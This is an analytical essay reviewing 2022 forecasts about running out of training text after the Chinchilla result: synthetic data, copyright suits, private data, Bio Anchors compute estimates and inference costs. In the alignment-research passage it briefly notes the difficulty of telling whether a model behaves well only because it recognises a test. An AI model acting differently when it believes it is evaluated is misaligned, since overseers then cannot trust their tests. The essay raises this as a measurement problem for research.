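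Developers now generate training text on a very large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the data company DatologyAI produced over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's models, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web pages, 1 trillion in various languages and 800 billion of code. If all of it went into the 20-trillion-token collection prepared for Trinity Large, only about 12 trillion tokens were human-written. *BeyondWeb* (2025) lists xAI and the developers of Kimi among those that have spent heavily on rewritten text, and notes that OpenAI singled out synthetic data as important to GPT-5. The leading American companies have said little about the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their training text is machine-written.

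Most of the documented generated text differs from the kind ESRogs had in mind. DatologyAI's web programme uses a model to rewrite good pages in other formats and styles. Rewriting adds few new facts, but a model seems to learn more from several versions of a passage than from repeats of the same one. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compares generated text with plain repetition for models with a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Generated text gave 5.2 times as many effective tokens. The largest of these models had 2 billion parameters.

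Training on model-written text can improve a model, although the usual objection is that models trained this way get worse over time. In a simple case, Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters write text, mixed that with the original text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model was clearly better than the first, and they attributed the absence of collapse to the real text in the mixture. Generated tokens also don't have to be as good as human-written ones, because a developer can always make more. But rewriting only stretches the existing supply of text, perhaps several times over, and the information still comes mostly from the original pages.

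### Code, video and checkable tasks

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried replacing missing text with computer code. They trained models on mixtures of English and Python and found that code could make up half the data without hurting results on language tasks. They estimated that by adding code and making four passes over the mixture, a developer could get eight times as many useful tokens as from one pass over the English text alone. This helps most in languages with little written material. The largest developers already use a great deal of code, so they have less to gain.

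Images, audio and video would enlarge the supply far more, to as much as 20,000 trillion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate, but that figure doesn't measure how useful the tokens would be for training. A model might learn a lot about how objects move from video but very little about contract law. A count of video tokens also can't simply be inserted into a formula fitted to text.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks challenges the argument's first premise, that better models need a lower loss. The model makes many attempts at mathematics or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model can get much better at solving problems this way without getting any better at predicting web pages. The method resembles ESRogs's idea of generation followed by evaluation, since the checker supplies information that was not in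 the training text.

Reinforcement learning still depends on ordinary training on text, because a model that never solves a problem never gets a reward to learn from. It also works best where a machine can check the answer, which is harder for a legal argument or a business plan than for a proof. In *Slowdown After 2028*, published in 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about compute and data, saw signs that this training might mostly be bringing out abilities the model had already acquired from text. If so, text would still limit how capable models could become. AI's progress in mathematics and programming since then is evidence against a low limit in those two fields, but they are also the fields where checking is easiest.

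### The case that the limit still matters

Nesov argued more broadly that several limits would arrive together. Unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success, funding can't support the current growth of training compute beyond about 2029, and natural text will run out at around the same time. Nesov expected that repeating this decade's increase in pre-training compute would then take until about 2050. This argument can hold even if a shortage of text wouldn't stop progress by itself, as long as text runs out when money also becomes tight.

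A rough calculation supports the timing. It assumes 50 trillion tokens of usable text, the low end of Epoch AI's range for the indexed web. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over that text would train a model with 2.5 trillion parameters using 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 20 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Four passes would allow a run of 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, and sixteen would allow 1.9 × 10^29. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* estimates that a six-month run of 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP on the chips then arriving would need about 15 million of them, 30 gigawatts of power and $800 billion. Cheaper chips will lower that cost, but a developer who followed the Chinchilla rule and repeated text freely would reach financial limits at roughly the scale where repetition stopped helping.

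Small models reach the limit much sooner. A model with 70 billion parameters could train on all 50 trillion tokens with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, little more than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A small model can learn more from the same text if it is trained to match a larger model's full set of probabilities for each token.

A text shortage could also slow progress without stopping it. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* points out that under scaling laws, small improvements have always required exponentially more data and compute. New text continues to bring improvement at that slow rate, and repeated text brings less. People learn from far less text than models do, so better methods must be possible, but nobody can forecast when researchers will find them the way one can forecast data centre construction. A text shortage therefore makes progress harder to predict, even if it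 doesn't slow it much.

### How the 2022 predictions turned out

Galactica showed that the prediction that seeing text twice would noticeably harm very large models was wrong, at least when the whole collection is repeated. Nardo's scenario, in which only parameter counts grow, was never properly tested, because its cap on text was too low and developers kept enlarging their training sets.

ESRogs correctly predicted, when there was little public evidence for it, that developers would generate and select their own data, but was only partly right about why. Developers began generating trillions of tokens before they had used up the usable text on the web, and they seem to want better text as much as more of it. The evaluation of generated answers that ESRogs described has worked best in mathematics and programming.

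In another reply to the question under Cotra's post, a commenter thought that data requirements would do little to block capability improvements, because nobody had yet tried hard to use data efficiently. The commenter expected researchers to find some easy gains within two years and would "be surprised if data limitations still feel as salient in 2025".

The first prediction has held up well so far. Muennighoff and colleagues published their results on repetition nine months later, and models went on improving quickly through 2025 and 2026. That doesn't prove text was never a constraint, since companies also spent more on reinforcement learning, and their pre-training might have gone better with more text. The second prediction was wrong. In August 2025 *BeyondWeb* described a "data wall", and a month later Kim and colleagues were preparing for a future with far more compute than text. In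 2026 Lovelace and colleagues opened their paper by calling data, rather than compute, the bottleneck. Much of the work on getting more out of limited text came in 2025 and 2026, when the commenter had expected people to have stopped worrying about a shortage.

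## Who and what a shortage of text would favour

If text is scarce, whoever holds text that others can't get has an advantage. In 2022, forecasters used this idea to predict which companies and governments would lead in AI, whether they could agree to restrain it, and which subjects AI would master first. Of the eight implications Nardo drew from the DeepMind paper, Nardo was most confident that data would run out early, then that subjects with plentiful data would have an advantage, and then that owners of private data would.

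Some of these predictions are hard to score because developers did not run out of public text on Nardo's schedule. The success of other firms before then doesn't refute the reasoning that firms with private text would win once public text ran out.

### Companies with private text

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, expected companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to fall behind Google, Facebook and Apple, which hold enormous amounts of email and private messages. Nardo made a similar argument, and predicted that public text would run out by 2024 and that Facebook, Google and Apple would then have an advantage over OpenAI, DeepMind and EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open models.

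ESRogs objected that Google owned DeepMind, though another commenter pointed out that Alphabet owned both. Nardo replied that little information passed between Google and DeepMind, that Google had wasted most of PaLM's training budget because DeepMind hadn't shared its results, and that it would probably be illegal for Google to share its private data with DeepMind. Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google's main AI laboratory in April 2023, which removed at least the obstacle to sharing results.

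The value of private text depends on how short of text its owner's rivals are. A developer with half the ideal amount can make up the difference by building a larger model, with little extra compute, but one with only a fifth can't. Closed platforms and messaging apps hold several times as much text as the indexed web, so a company that could train on all of that private text might have been very hard to catch. But each company holds only part of it, and a model trained on private messages might repeat them to strangers.

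In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Apple, one of the supposed winners, now relies on Google's models. The two companies announced in January that the next Apple Foundation Models would be based on Gemini, which Apple had judged "the most capable foundation" (Google, 2026). AppleInsider (2026) reports that the deal gives Google no access to Apple users' data. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, was still trying to catch up in October, when it launched models that it said could compete at the frontier. Fried (2026) called them an important test of the company's investments.

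The prediction was wrong about whether Apple, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would lead after 2024. Google did well, but it also had its own chips, a lot of money and many of the field's best researchers, so its success is weak evidence that email was valuable.

The claim that private text would decide the race once public text ran out has hardly been tested, because there has been no shortage and the companies with the most private text seem to have made little use of it. Meta said that all of Llama 3's training text came from publicly available sources. OpenAI and Anthropic have acquired private text of their own from users' conversations, many of which they train on unless the users opt out. If human text does become scarce, the companies with popular chatbots may be the ones that benefit.

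### Copyright as a price on text

Forecasters also thought that privacy and copyright law could become ways to slow AI, since restricting developers' access to text matters more when text is scarce. Nardo's essay offers a useful way to think about this, though it doesn't apply it to the law. It describes a developer with a fixed budget for both training compute and data. As text gets more expensive, the developer should train a larger model on less text than the compute-optimal split would suggest.

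DeepMind's formula shows how much less. Suppose every token costs the same, and let s be the share of the budget that goes on compute. With the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, the best ratio is roughly

D / N ≈ 20 × s^2.8.

When text is free, the optimal ratio is the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but it falls to about 3 when half the money goes on text. So if the law made text expensive enough, developers would move part of the way back to the large, undertrained models of 2021.

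The best-known price for text so far comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over pirated books. A judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) puts this at about $3,000 per book. A book of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, so Anthropic is paying a little over 2 cents per token. At that rate, the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 would cost about $350 billion.

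Developers can train on books lawfully for far less than that, however. The settlement concerned piracy, and JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that Judge William Alsup had already held that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally. At $20 a copy, the roughly half a million books in the settlement would cost $10 million, plus scanning. They would supply only about 65 billion tokens, less than 0.5 per cent of Llama 3.1's training set.

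Other judges have taken different views. The main legal question in the United States is whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Contreras (2026), a law professor, summarised the early rulings in July, and the table adds later developments.

| Case | Material | Ruling on training | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Summaries of points of law | Not fair use | Upheld on appeal in September |
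| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Books | Fair use, but building a library of pirated books was not | Settled, with appeals against the settlement |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Books | Fair use here, because the authors argued their case badly; usually not | Other issues still to be tried |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | News articles | None yet | Awaiting a ruling |

The Ross case is the only one of the four in which a developer went out of business. Ross Intelligence used thousands of Thomson Reuters's summaries to train a competing legal search engine. It closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, four years before a judge ruled on fair use. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the decision against Ross as the first of its kind by a US appeals court. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content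 Fight*, however, the court stressed that Ross's product did not generate text, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in the pending cases.

The New York Times case could matter much more. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works at issue at 10.8 million. If they average a thousand words, they come to about 14 billion tokens, or 0.1 per cent of Llama 3.1's training set. OpenAI could easily do without that much text, but a ruling against it could encourage other owners of text to demand payment from developers. Even if OpenAI lost, training might remain partly legal, since the Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training was likely fair use but that reproducing fetched web pages in answers likely was not.

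Some owners have made deals. Disney agreed in December 2025 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let its video generator use Disney characters, and PYMNTS notes that Warner Music settled with two AI music companies. These agreements cover characters and music, where a particular owner's work is hard to replace. But a developer that cannot get one newspaper's articles can usually find another account of the same events.

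So far, copyright has cost developers money without visibly slowing the largest ones. Anthropic agreed to the biggest copyright settlement on record and still has some of the strongest models. But it is too early to call the prediction wrong. Early in 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw judges moving towards the view that general-purpose training is highly transformative, which favours fair use, but it also found sharp disagreements on other issues. In November, Williams (2026) still described the question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

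Privacy law has had a smaller but clearer effect. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train on European users' public posts, but not their private messages, after Ireland's privacy regulator intervened. Meta went ahead with the plan about a year later.

### China, Europe and the chances of agreement

Nardo extended the argument from companies to governments. A government willing and able to seize its citizens' data would have an advantage once public text ran out, so China would gain and the European Union would lose.

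China does have strong developers, and Alibaba's Qwen3 has one of the largest training sets that any company has disclosed. But Alibaba attributed the set's growth to web pages, text extracted from documents and material written by its earlier models. As with private companies, the supposed advantage seems not to have been used, since there is no public sign that the Chinese government handed over citizens' messages. Chinese developers also remain behind the leading American ones, which had no such help. Europe has no leading developer, but it had none in 2022 either, and a lack of money and computing power explains that at least as well as privacy law.

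The 2022 argument left out competition between countries, which has affected the law. If strict rules put a country at a disadvantage, its government has a reason to loosen them. In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed OpenAI against the New York Times. The New Indian Express' *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) quotes a senior official's promise not to let the country fall behind "foreign adversaries" through a mistaken reading of copyright law. People who hope to slow AI through copyright therefore face more resistance as text becomes more important.

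Nardo also drew the hopeful conclusion that a shortage of text should make it easier to coordinate on governing AI. Only about a dozen actors had access to massive private collections of text, they all knew of each other, and small groups often find it easier to agree.

This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that China would gain most from the shortage. Any useful agreement would then have to include China, and two rival governments may find it harder to agree than twenty companies in one country. The number of leading developers turned out to be small, but mainly because few companies can afford the compute. Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but these didn't limit how much text or compute anyone could use. Private text never became a requirement for competing, so the specific prediction went untested. The experience with compute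 suggests that having few competitors isn't enough to produce restraint.

### Subjects with plenty of data

Nardo's prediction about subjects has been the most accurate. If data limits language models, they should improve faster in subjects where data is plentiful. Nardo therefore expected faster progress in elementary mathematics than in high-school biology, both subjects in the MMLU benchmark, because developers can generate unlimited problems in mathematics but not in biology.

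AI has advanced especially quickly in mathematics and programming, and by late 2026 it was solving well-known open problems in mathematics. Comparing benchmark scores in high-school biology and elementary mathematics is a weak test, however. In DeepMind's results, Chinchilla already scored about 80 per cent in biology and about 42 per cent in mathematics. Biology could rise by at most about 20 points, so mathematics was almost bound to improve more.

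Those scores also count against the explanation, because the model did worse in the subject with unlimited data. A developer could generate endless biology text too, but would have no easy way to tell whether it was true. In arithmetic, a program can check every answer, and training on checked attempts has driven much of the later progress.

Formal proofs help to separate the two explanations. Mathematicians write them in a special language so that a computer can check each step. Very little of this text existed in 2022, yet AI systems now write long formal proofs. Automatic checking can explain that, but the amount of human-written data can't. Fiction is the opposite case, with a vast literature but no agreed way to mark an answer right or wrong.

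This distinction matters for Nardo's most worrying conclusion. The literature on capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, is many orders of magnitude larger than the literature on alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. If models learn best where there is most text, AI will master capabilities research first. More powerful systems would then arrive before AI could provide the help with alignment that some people hope for. Nardo suggested compiling and expanding a dataset of alignment research, work that other researchers had already begun.

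A small literature is probably less of a handicap than this argument assumes. Much alignment research consists of writing code, training models and analysing results, and a model can learn those skills from the far larger literature on machine learning. But if progress depends on checking results, alignment research may still be at a disadvantage. A researcher can measure within hours whether a new training method lowered the loss, but it is much harder to measure whether a model would behave well in a situation its developers never tested, or whether it is behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

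Developers now use AI for a growing share of both capabilities and alignment research, but there is no common scale for comparing how well it does each. The evidence from mathematics favours Nardo's view that AI is better at capabilities research, but it suggests a different remedy. Better ways of telling whether an alignment method has worked would help more than a larger collection of alignment papers.

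## How much compute a given capability would need

After DeepMind's result, forecasters who thought transformative AI required a model of a certain size had to raise their estimates of the compute needed, while those who thought it required a certain loss had to lower theirs. DeepMind estimated that a model of Gopher's size needs about 17 times the compute Gopher received to be compute-optimal. But a developer can match Gopher's loss with a quarter to a half of Gopher's compute by training a smaller model on more text.

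### From the brain to a training run

In Bio Anchors, Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it. Nobody had such a model to measure, so she used the human brain as evidence of how much computation general intelligence takes. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her report, *grokking bioanchors*, lists the six ways she estimated training compute from the brain and the weight she gave each.

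| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model, with 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10^32 | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
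| Genome | A model as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are much too low. Cotra told Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, that her estimates spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

The three horizon anchors carry 65 per cent of the weight, and a scaling law matters most for these. Cotra derived them in five steps:

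1. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and Cotra counted each firing as roughly one operation, so the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second.
2. A transformative model might get by with a tenth of that, since it doesn't have to do everything a person can. But human designs are often much less efficient than evolved ones, as cameras are compared with eyes, and Cotra allowed a factor of 100 for this. The two adjustments together give 10^16 operations per second.
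3. Existing neural networks have a typical ratio of parameters to operations, which turns 10^16 operations per second into a number of parameters.
4. A scaling law gives the number of data points needed to train that many parameters.
5. The horizon length is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well, and it determines how much experience one data point contains. For a language model, a data point can be a single word. For a model that plays the strategy game StarCraft, it might be a ten-minute game.

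The seconds here are subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second, which for reading is three or four words. Training compute is then roughly

operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points.

This calculation starts with the size of the model, which doesn't depend on how good the model is. Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the compute and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later judged the original date twenty years too late.

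### How fast data grows with size

For the fourth step, Cotra had estimated that the number of data points grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. She relied heavily on the results of Kaplan and colleagues. DeepMind found that data should grow in proportion to N.

On the day the Chinchilla paper reached LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wondered what it meant for Bio Anchors. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, replied with an example where transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones. If data grows as N^0.8, where N is model size, they need 10^4 times as much data and 10^5 × 10^4 = 10^9 times as much compute. If data grows as N, they need 10^5 times as much data and 10^10 times as much compute. In this example, the DeepMind result therefore raised the compute requirement tenfold.

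The increase would have been much larger if Cotra had used the Kaplan rule itself, under which data grows only as N^0.37. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 is closer to the 0.74 implied by the formula for loss that Kaplan and colleagues fitted at OpenAI. That is the exponent at which data remains equally adequate as the model gets larger. The table applies several exponents to Hilton's example.

| Data grows as | Where the exponent comes from | Extra data | Extra compute |
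|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.37 | The Kaplan rule | 70 times | 7 × 10^6 times |
| N^0.8 | Bio Anchors | 10,000 times | 10^9 times |
| N^1 | The Chinchilla rule | 100,000 times | 10^10 times |
| N^1.17 | DeepMind's third method | 740,000 times | 7 × 10^10 times |

Bio Anchors was thus already much closer to the Chinchilla rule than to the rule that had guided OpenAI when it trained GPT-3.

Hilton thought the correction would delay the forecast by a few years, to the extent that one trusted the neural network anchors. The growth rates in Bio Anchors support this. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, and spending would double every two years after 2025. At those rates, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. The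 same increase would take longer later in the century, because Cotra capped spending at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

Even this probably overstates how much the Chinchilla result matters for Cotra's estimate. When nostalgebraist reread her report, it was clear that she had used a broad range of exponents rather than committing to 0.8, with substantial weight on data growing as fast as N or faster. The Chinchilla result therefore shifted weight within a range that already included the correct exponent, and nostalgebraist concluded that it was less relevant than it had first seemed.

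The later evidence justifies a broad range of compute estimates. DeepSeek found that optimal model size grows as compute to the power of 0.450 to 0.578, depending on the training text. This implies that data grows with model size N as N^1.22 to N^0.73, and that the compute needed in Hilton's example is 10^11 to 4 × 10^8 times the current amount. Cotra's data exponent of 0.8 falls within DeepSeek's range, and a different training text can change the exponent by more than the correction from 0.8 to 1.

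Hilton's example also leaves out part of the increase in compute, because it starts from current models, which were themselves trained on too little text. Suppose a language model performs 10^16 operations and reads five tokens per subjective second. A model with N parameters uses 2N operations per token, so this one has about 10^15 parameters. Scaling up GPT-3's 300 billion tokens in proportion to N^0.8 gives about 300 trillion tokens and a training run of 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP. The Chinchilla rule gives 20,000 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, or 66 times as much. A factor of 5.6 comes from the change in exponent, and a factor of 12 from correcting GPT-3's shortage of training text.

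Cotra did not scale up from GPT-3 alone, so her estimates were not necessarily 66 times too low. Her median for the short horizon was already about 10^32 FLOP, partly because its typical data point lasts about 30 subjective seconds instead of the fraction of a second it takes to read one token. She told Filan that horizon length was the second most important input, after the brain's computation. It ranges over a factor of a billion in her model, so it matters far more than a correction by a factor of 10 or even 66.

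### Reaching the same loss with less compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Hilton that the result should shorten timelines overall because developers now knew how to reach a given level of performance with less compute.

By DeepMind's original formula, PaLM has a size penalty of 0.042 and a data penalty of 0.192, for a total of 0.234. Many combinations of parameters and tokens give the same total. The combination that needs the least compute is the one where 0.34 times the size penalty equals 0.28 times the data penalty (0.34 and 0.28 are the formula's exponents). That makes the size penalty 0.106 and the data penalty 0.128, which correspond to 35 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. Training that model would take about 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP, so Google could have reached the same total with about 72 per cent less compute than the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP it used for PaLM.

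Nardo put the saving at 74.9 per cent, but used 585 billion training tokens for PaLM, where Google reported 780 billion. The dataset behind Nardo's essay had probably counted words instead of tokens, since 585 is exactly three-quarters of 780. This mistake makes little difference here, but the constants in the formula matter much more. With the constants Epoch AI fitted in 2024, the saving on PaLM falls to 42 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation for the other large models of the period.

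| Model | Saving with DeepMind's original constants | Saving with Epoch AI's constants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 66% | 39% |
| Gopher | 75% | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 84% | 66% |
| PaLM | 72% | 42% |

With the better constants, developers could have reached the same losses using a third to three-fifths of the compute. The saving would have grown if they had continued to follow the Kaplan rule. At 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, that rule gives a model with 8.3 trillion parameters, and a better split between parameters and training data would reach the same loss with about a quarter of that compute.

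Hilton doubted that this changed much. A better method shortens a forecast only if it exceeds the progress the forecaster already expected, and Hilton did not think this one amounted to several extra years of progress. The assumptions in Bio Anchors support that view. It had algorithmic efficiency doubling every two to three years, and DeepMind published its result about two years after Cotra did most of her work, so halving the compute needed is roughly what her model would have predicted. The saving did, however, come on top of any other improvements researchers had made.

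Tying capability to a fixed loss is also hard in practice, because nobody knows what loss a transformative model would have. Cotra gave Filan a similar reason for starting from the brain instead of extending the trend in what AI could do. She found the brain's computation easier to estimate than AI's progress, about which people disagreed widely. Some had told her that AI had automated only 0.1 per cent of jobs and that transformative AI was a thousand years away. Others thought it was a couple of years away, because vision, hearing, movement and language were all solved and only needed combining.

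### Whether a better method can raise the requirement

In her August 2022 update, Cotra cited the change from N^0.8 to N as a reason to expect that more data would be necessary. A reader found this confusing because the old training method still worked as well as before. Developers could keep using it, so discovering a better one should only lower the compute needed.

This is correct as a claim about the real requirement, which is the least compute that could produce a given ability using any possible training method. Adding another method can't raise that minimum. But an estimate of the requirement can still go up if it relied on a mistaken belief about what the old method would achieve.

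Another commenter explained how the result could push the date back. If the brain is a roughly optimal learner for its size, then an AI of the same size has to be trained optimally to match it, and DeepMind had shown that optimal training takes more data than people thought. If the target is a particular loss instead, the same result brings the date forward. The first reader accepted this logic but not the premise about the brain, arguing that evolution had limited both the brain's size and the amount of experience it gets, so there was no reason to expect the balance between them to be optimal in a sense that carries over to neural networks.

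DeepMind compared language models only with one another, so its experiments don't show whether the premise is true. A brain-sized model trained on too little text might still be transformative.

In the March thread, nostalgebraist had already pointed out that the result affects Bio Anchors oddly. It should make advanced AI arrive sooner, unless finding enough data became a practical problem, but it makes the Bio Anchors date later because that forecast fixes the number of parameters. The forecast is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'" and doesn't account for that model getting better as training methods improve.

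Kokotajlo's solution was to lower the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. A fairly small reduction would cancel Hilton's correction completely. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a model 3.2 times smaller needs a tenth of the compute. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher by a larger factor than that.

Whether the estimate should fall that far depends on how it was derived. The figure of 10^15 operations per second for the brain doesn't depend on language models, so DeepMind's result gives no reason to change it. There is more reason to reduce Cotra's allowance for the inefficiency of human designs. If poor results from GPT-3 had made neural networks look inefficient for their size, those results were partly due to how GPT-3 was trained, and the allowance should shrink. But Cotra mostly justified the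 allowance with examples from other technologies, such as cameras and solar panels, so the case for a large reduction is not very strong.

The result could also make a fixed loss look harder to reach. Nardo compared OpenAI's and DeepMind's formulas over a wide range of model sizes and amounts of data, and DeepMind's predicted a higher loss over most of that range, including for very large models. With 10^15 parameters and 20,000 trillion tokens, OpenAI's formula predicts a loss of about 0.81, while DeepMind's can't go below 1.69. A forecaster with a target of 1.5 would have gone from thinking it would one day be affordable to thinking it was impossible.

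Nardo warned against taking this comparison at face value. OpenAI's formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it must fail at some scale. The two labs also used different text and tokenized it differently. nostalgebraist noticed more direct evidence of a problem in an appendix to DeepMind's paper, where the benefit of extra compute began to shrink at large scales. nostalgebraist suspected that OpenAI's learning-rate problem had made small datasets look worse than they were, which exaggerated the benefit of adding data. More data could still be the best use of extra compute, but all further progress would be slower than OpenAI's curves had suggested.

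### Whether the brain is a good guide to size

Several commenters went further and argued that the human brain is much larger than an equally able AI would have to be. In training a neural network, doubling the data takes as much compute as doubling the parameters. For an animal, doubling the data means a childhood twice as long, with more chances to die before reproducing, or neurons that work twice as fast, whereas a larger brain mainly needs more food. If experience was harder to increase than brain size, evolution would have favoured a large brain with little training, which is the mistake that developers made with Gopher. An AI trained on plenty of text could then match a person while having far fewer parameters.

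People take in little data relative to the size of their brains. Nardo estimated an upper limit by assuming that a person takes in 100,000 words a day for 50 years, at two tokens a word. That comes to 3.65 billion tokens. (Nardo's essay gives 5.48 million, which a commenter pointed out was about a thousand times too low.) With 10^15 synapses, a person gets about four tokens per million synapses, compared with 20 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla rule.

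Taken literally, however, the comparison between the brain and a language model gives an absurd answer. With Epoch AI's constants, a model with 10^15 parameters trained on 3.65 billion tokens would have the same loss as one with about 1.1 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens. OpenAI had trained models the size of the smaller one by 2020, and they were far less capable than a person. So the brain must either learn far more from each word than DeepMind's formula implies or learn a great deal from something other than words.

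Cannell estimated that people receive something like 10^15 bits through their senses before and while they learn from a much smaller amount of language. Cannell added that people learn in a sensible order, from material that earlier generations have selected, while a language model gets web pages in random order. Another commenter suggested that evolution had done much of the training in advance. Cannell replied that the genome is far too small to hold much of what an adult knows, and that most of it encodes the machinery of cells.

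Cannell's main objection to preferring the smaller model was that it confuses ability with intelligence. Ability depends mostly on the total amount of searching done in training, which is roughly the model's size multiplied by the length of its training. A small model can therefore match a larger one's ability by training for longer, using about the same amount of compute. But the larger model then learns new things faster, and Cannell regarded fast learning as the essence of intelligence. Another reason to prefer large models was that developers could get more compute much more easily than more good text.

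Cannell supported this by comparing total compute. If the brain performs 10^14 operations per second, a tenth of Cotra's figure, it has performed about 10^23 operations by age 30. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and Cannell judged it equivalent to at most a tenth of a brain. On those numbers, the brain is at least ten times as efficient as GPT-3, so it is hard to see the brain as a badly balanced learner that engineers could easily improve on.

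Cannell's first claim, that loss depends mostly on total compute, is only partly right. It holds near the best split between model size and training data, but Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same compute and had clearly different abilities. The second claim is stronger, because larger models do get more from each token, as Videau and colleagues later found. A forecaster who cares about how quickly an AI can master a new job, as well as what it knows at the end of training, has some reason to keep the estimate of model size high.

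Nardo suggested fixing the amount of data instead of model size, with either one person's experience or that of a whole line of ancestors as the target. A line of ancestors spanning two million years, at 200,000 tokens a day, would take in 146 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, that much text would train a model with 7.3 trillion parameters, using 6 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer who started from GPT-3 and followed the Kaplan rule would not use that much text until training compute reached about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. DeepMind's result therefore lowers the compute requirement by a factor of several hundred thousand when data is the anchor, but raises it when size is the anchor. Neither target is very convincing, though. Language models long ago trained on more words than one person encounters in a lifetime without becoming transformative, and ancestors don't pass on what they have heard in the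 way that a model keeps what it has read.

Models built since 2022 suggest that Bio Anchors set the required model size too high, at least for some kinds of work. Llama 3.1 405B performs about 4 × 10^12 operations per subjective second, roughly 1/2,500 of Cotra's 10^16. Training a model with 10^15 parameters would take 6 × 10^30 FLOP even with only one token per parameter, about 160,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B took and far more than anybody could afford by late 2026. The systems that now solve open problems in mathematics must therefore be much smaller than the model Cotra described. They often compensate by processing a very large number of tokens on a single problem, which operations per subjective second don't capture. They also haven't yet met Cotra's standard of making the world economy grow ten times as fast.

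## What a smaller model costs to run

A developer pays once to train a model, but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher and, with a quarter of the parameters, was also cheaper to run. Hoffmann and colleagues presented the lower running cost as an extra benefit of their result. It mattered more to forecasters, because the economic effect of an advanced AI depends partly on whether its work costs less than a person's.

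### Operations per token

A standard model does about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Gopher therefore needs about 560 billion operations per token, and Chinchilla needs about 140 billion, a quarter as many.

PaLM needs about 1.08 trillion. How much Google could have saved on running it depends on which replacement one has in mind.

| Replacement for PaLM | Parameters | Reduction in operations per token |
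|---|---|---|
| Same training compute, DeepMind's original constants (nostalgebraist) | 63 billion | 8.6-fold |
| Same training compute, DeepMind's own recommendation | 140 billion | 3.9-fold |
| Same training compute, Epoch AI's constants | 150 billion | 3.6-fold |
| Same loss, DeepMind's original constants | 35 billion | 15-fold |
| Same loss, Epoch AI's constants | 116 billion | 4.6-fold |

The 8.6-fold figure comes from the badly fitted formula, and a fourfold saving is closer to the truth.

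### What the count of operations leaves out

A model also has to fit in memory. At two bytes per parameter, Gopher takes up 560 gigabytes and Chinchilla 140. NVIDIA's A100, a standard data-centre chip in 2022, held at most 80 gigabytes, so Gopher needed at least seven of them and Chinchilla two. An A100 could do roughly 300 operations in the time it took to fetch one parameter from memory, but a single token needs only two operations per parameter. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so that each fetch serves many tokens. When there are few requests, the cost depends more on memory traffic than on arithmetic, but that traffic is also proportional to the number of parameters, so Chinchilla still costs about a quarter as much to run as Gopher.

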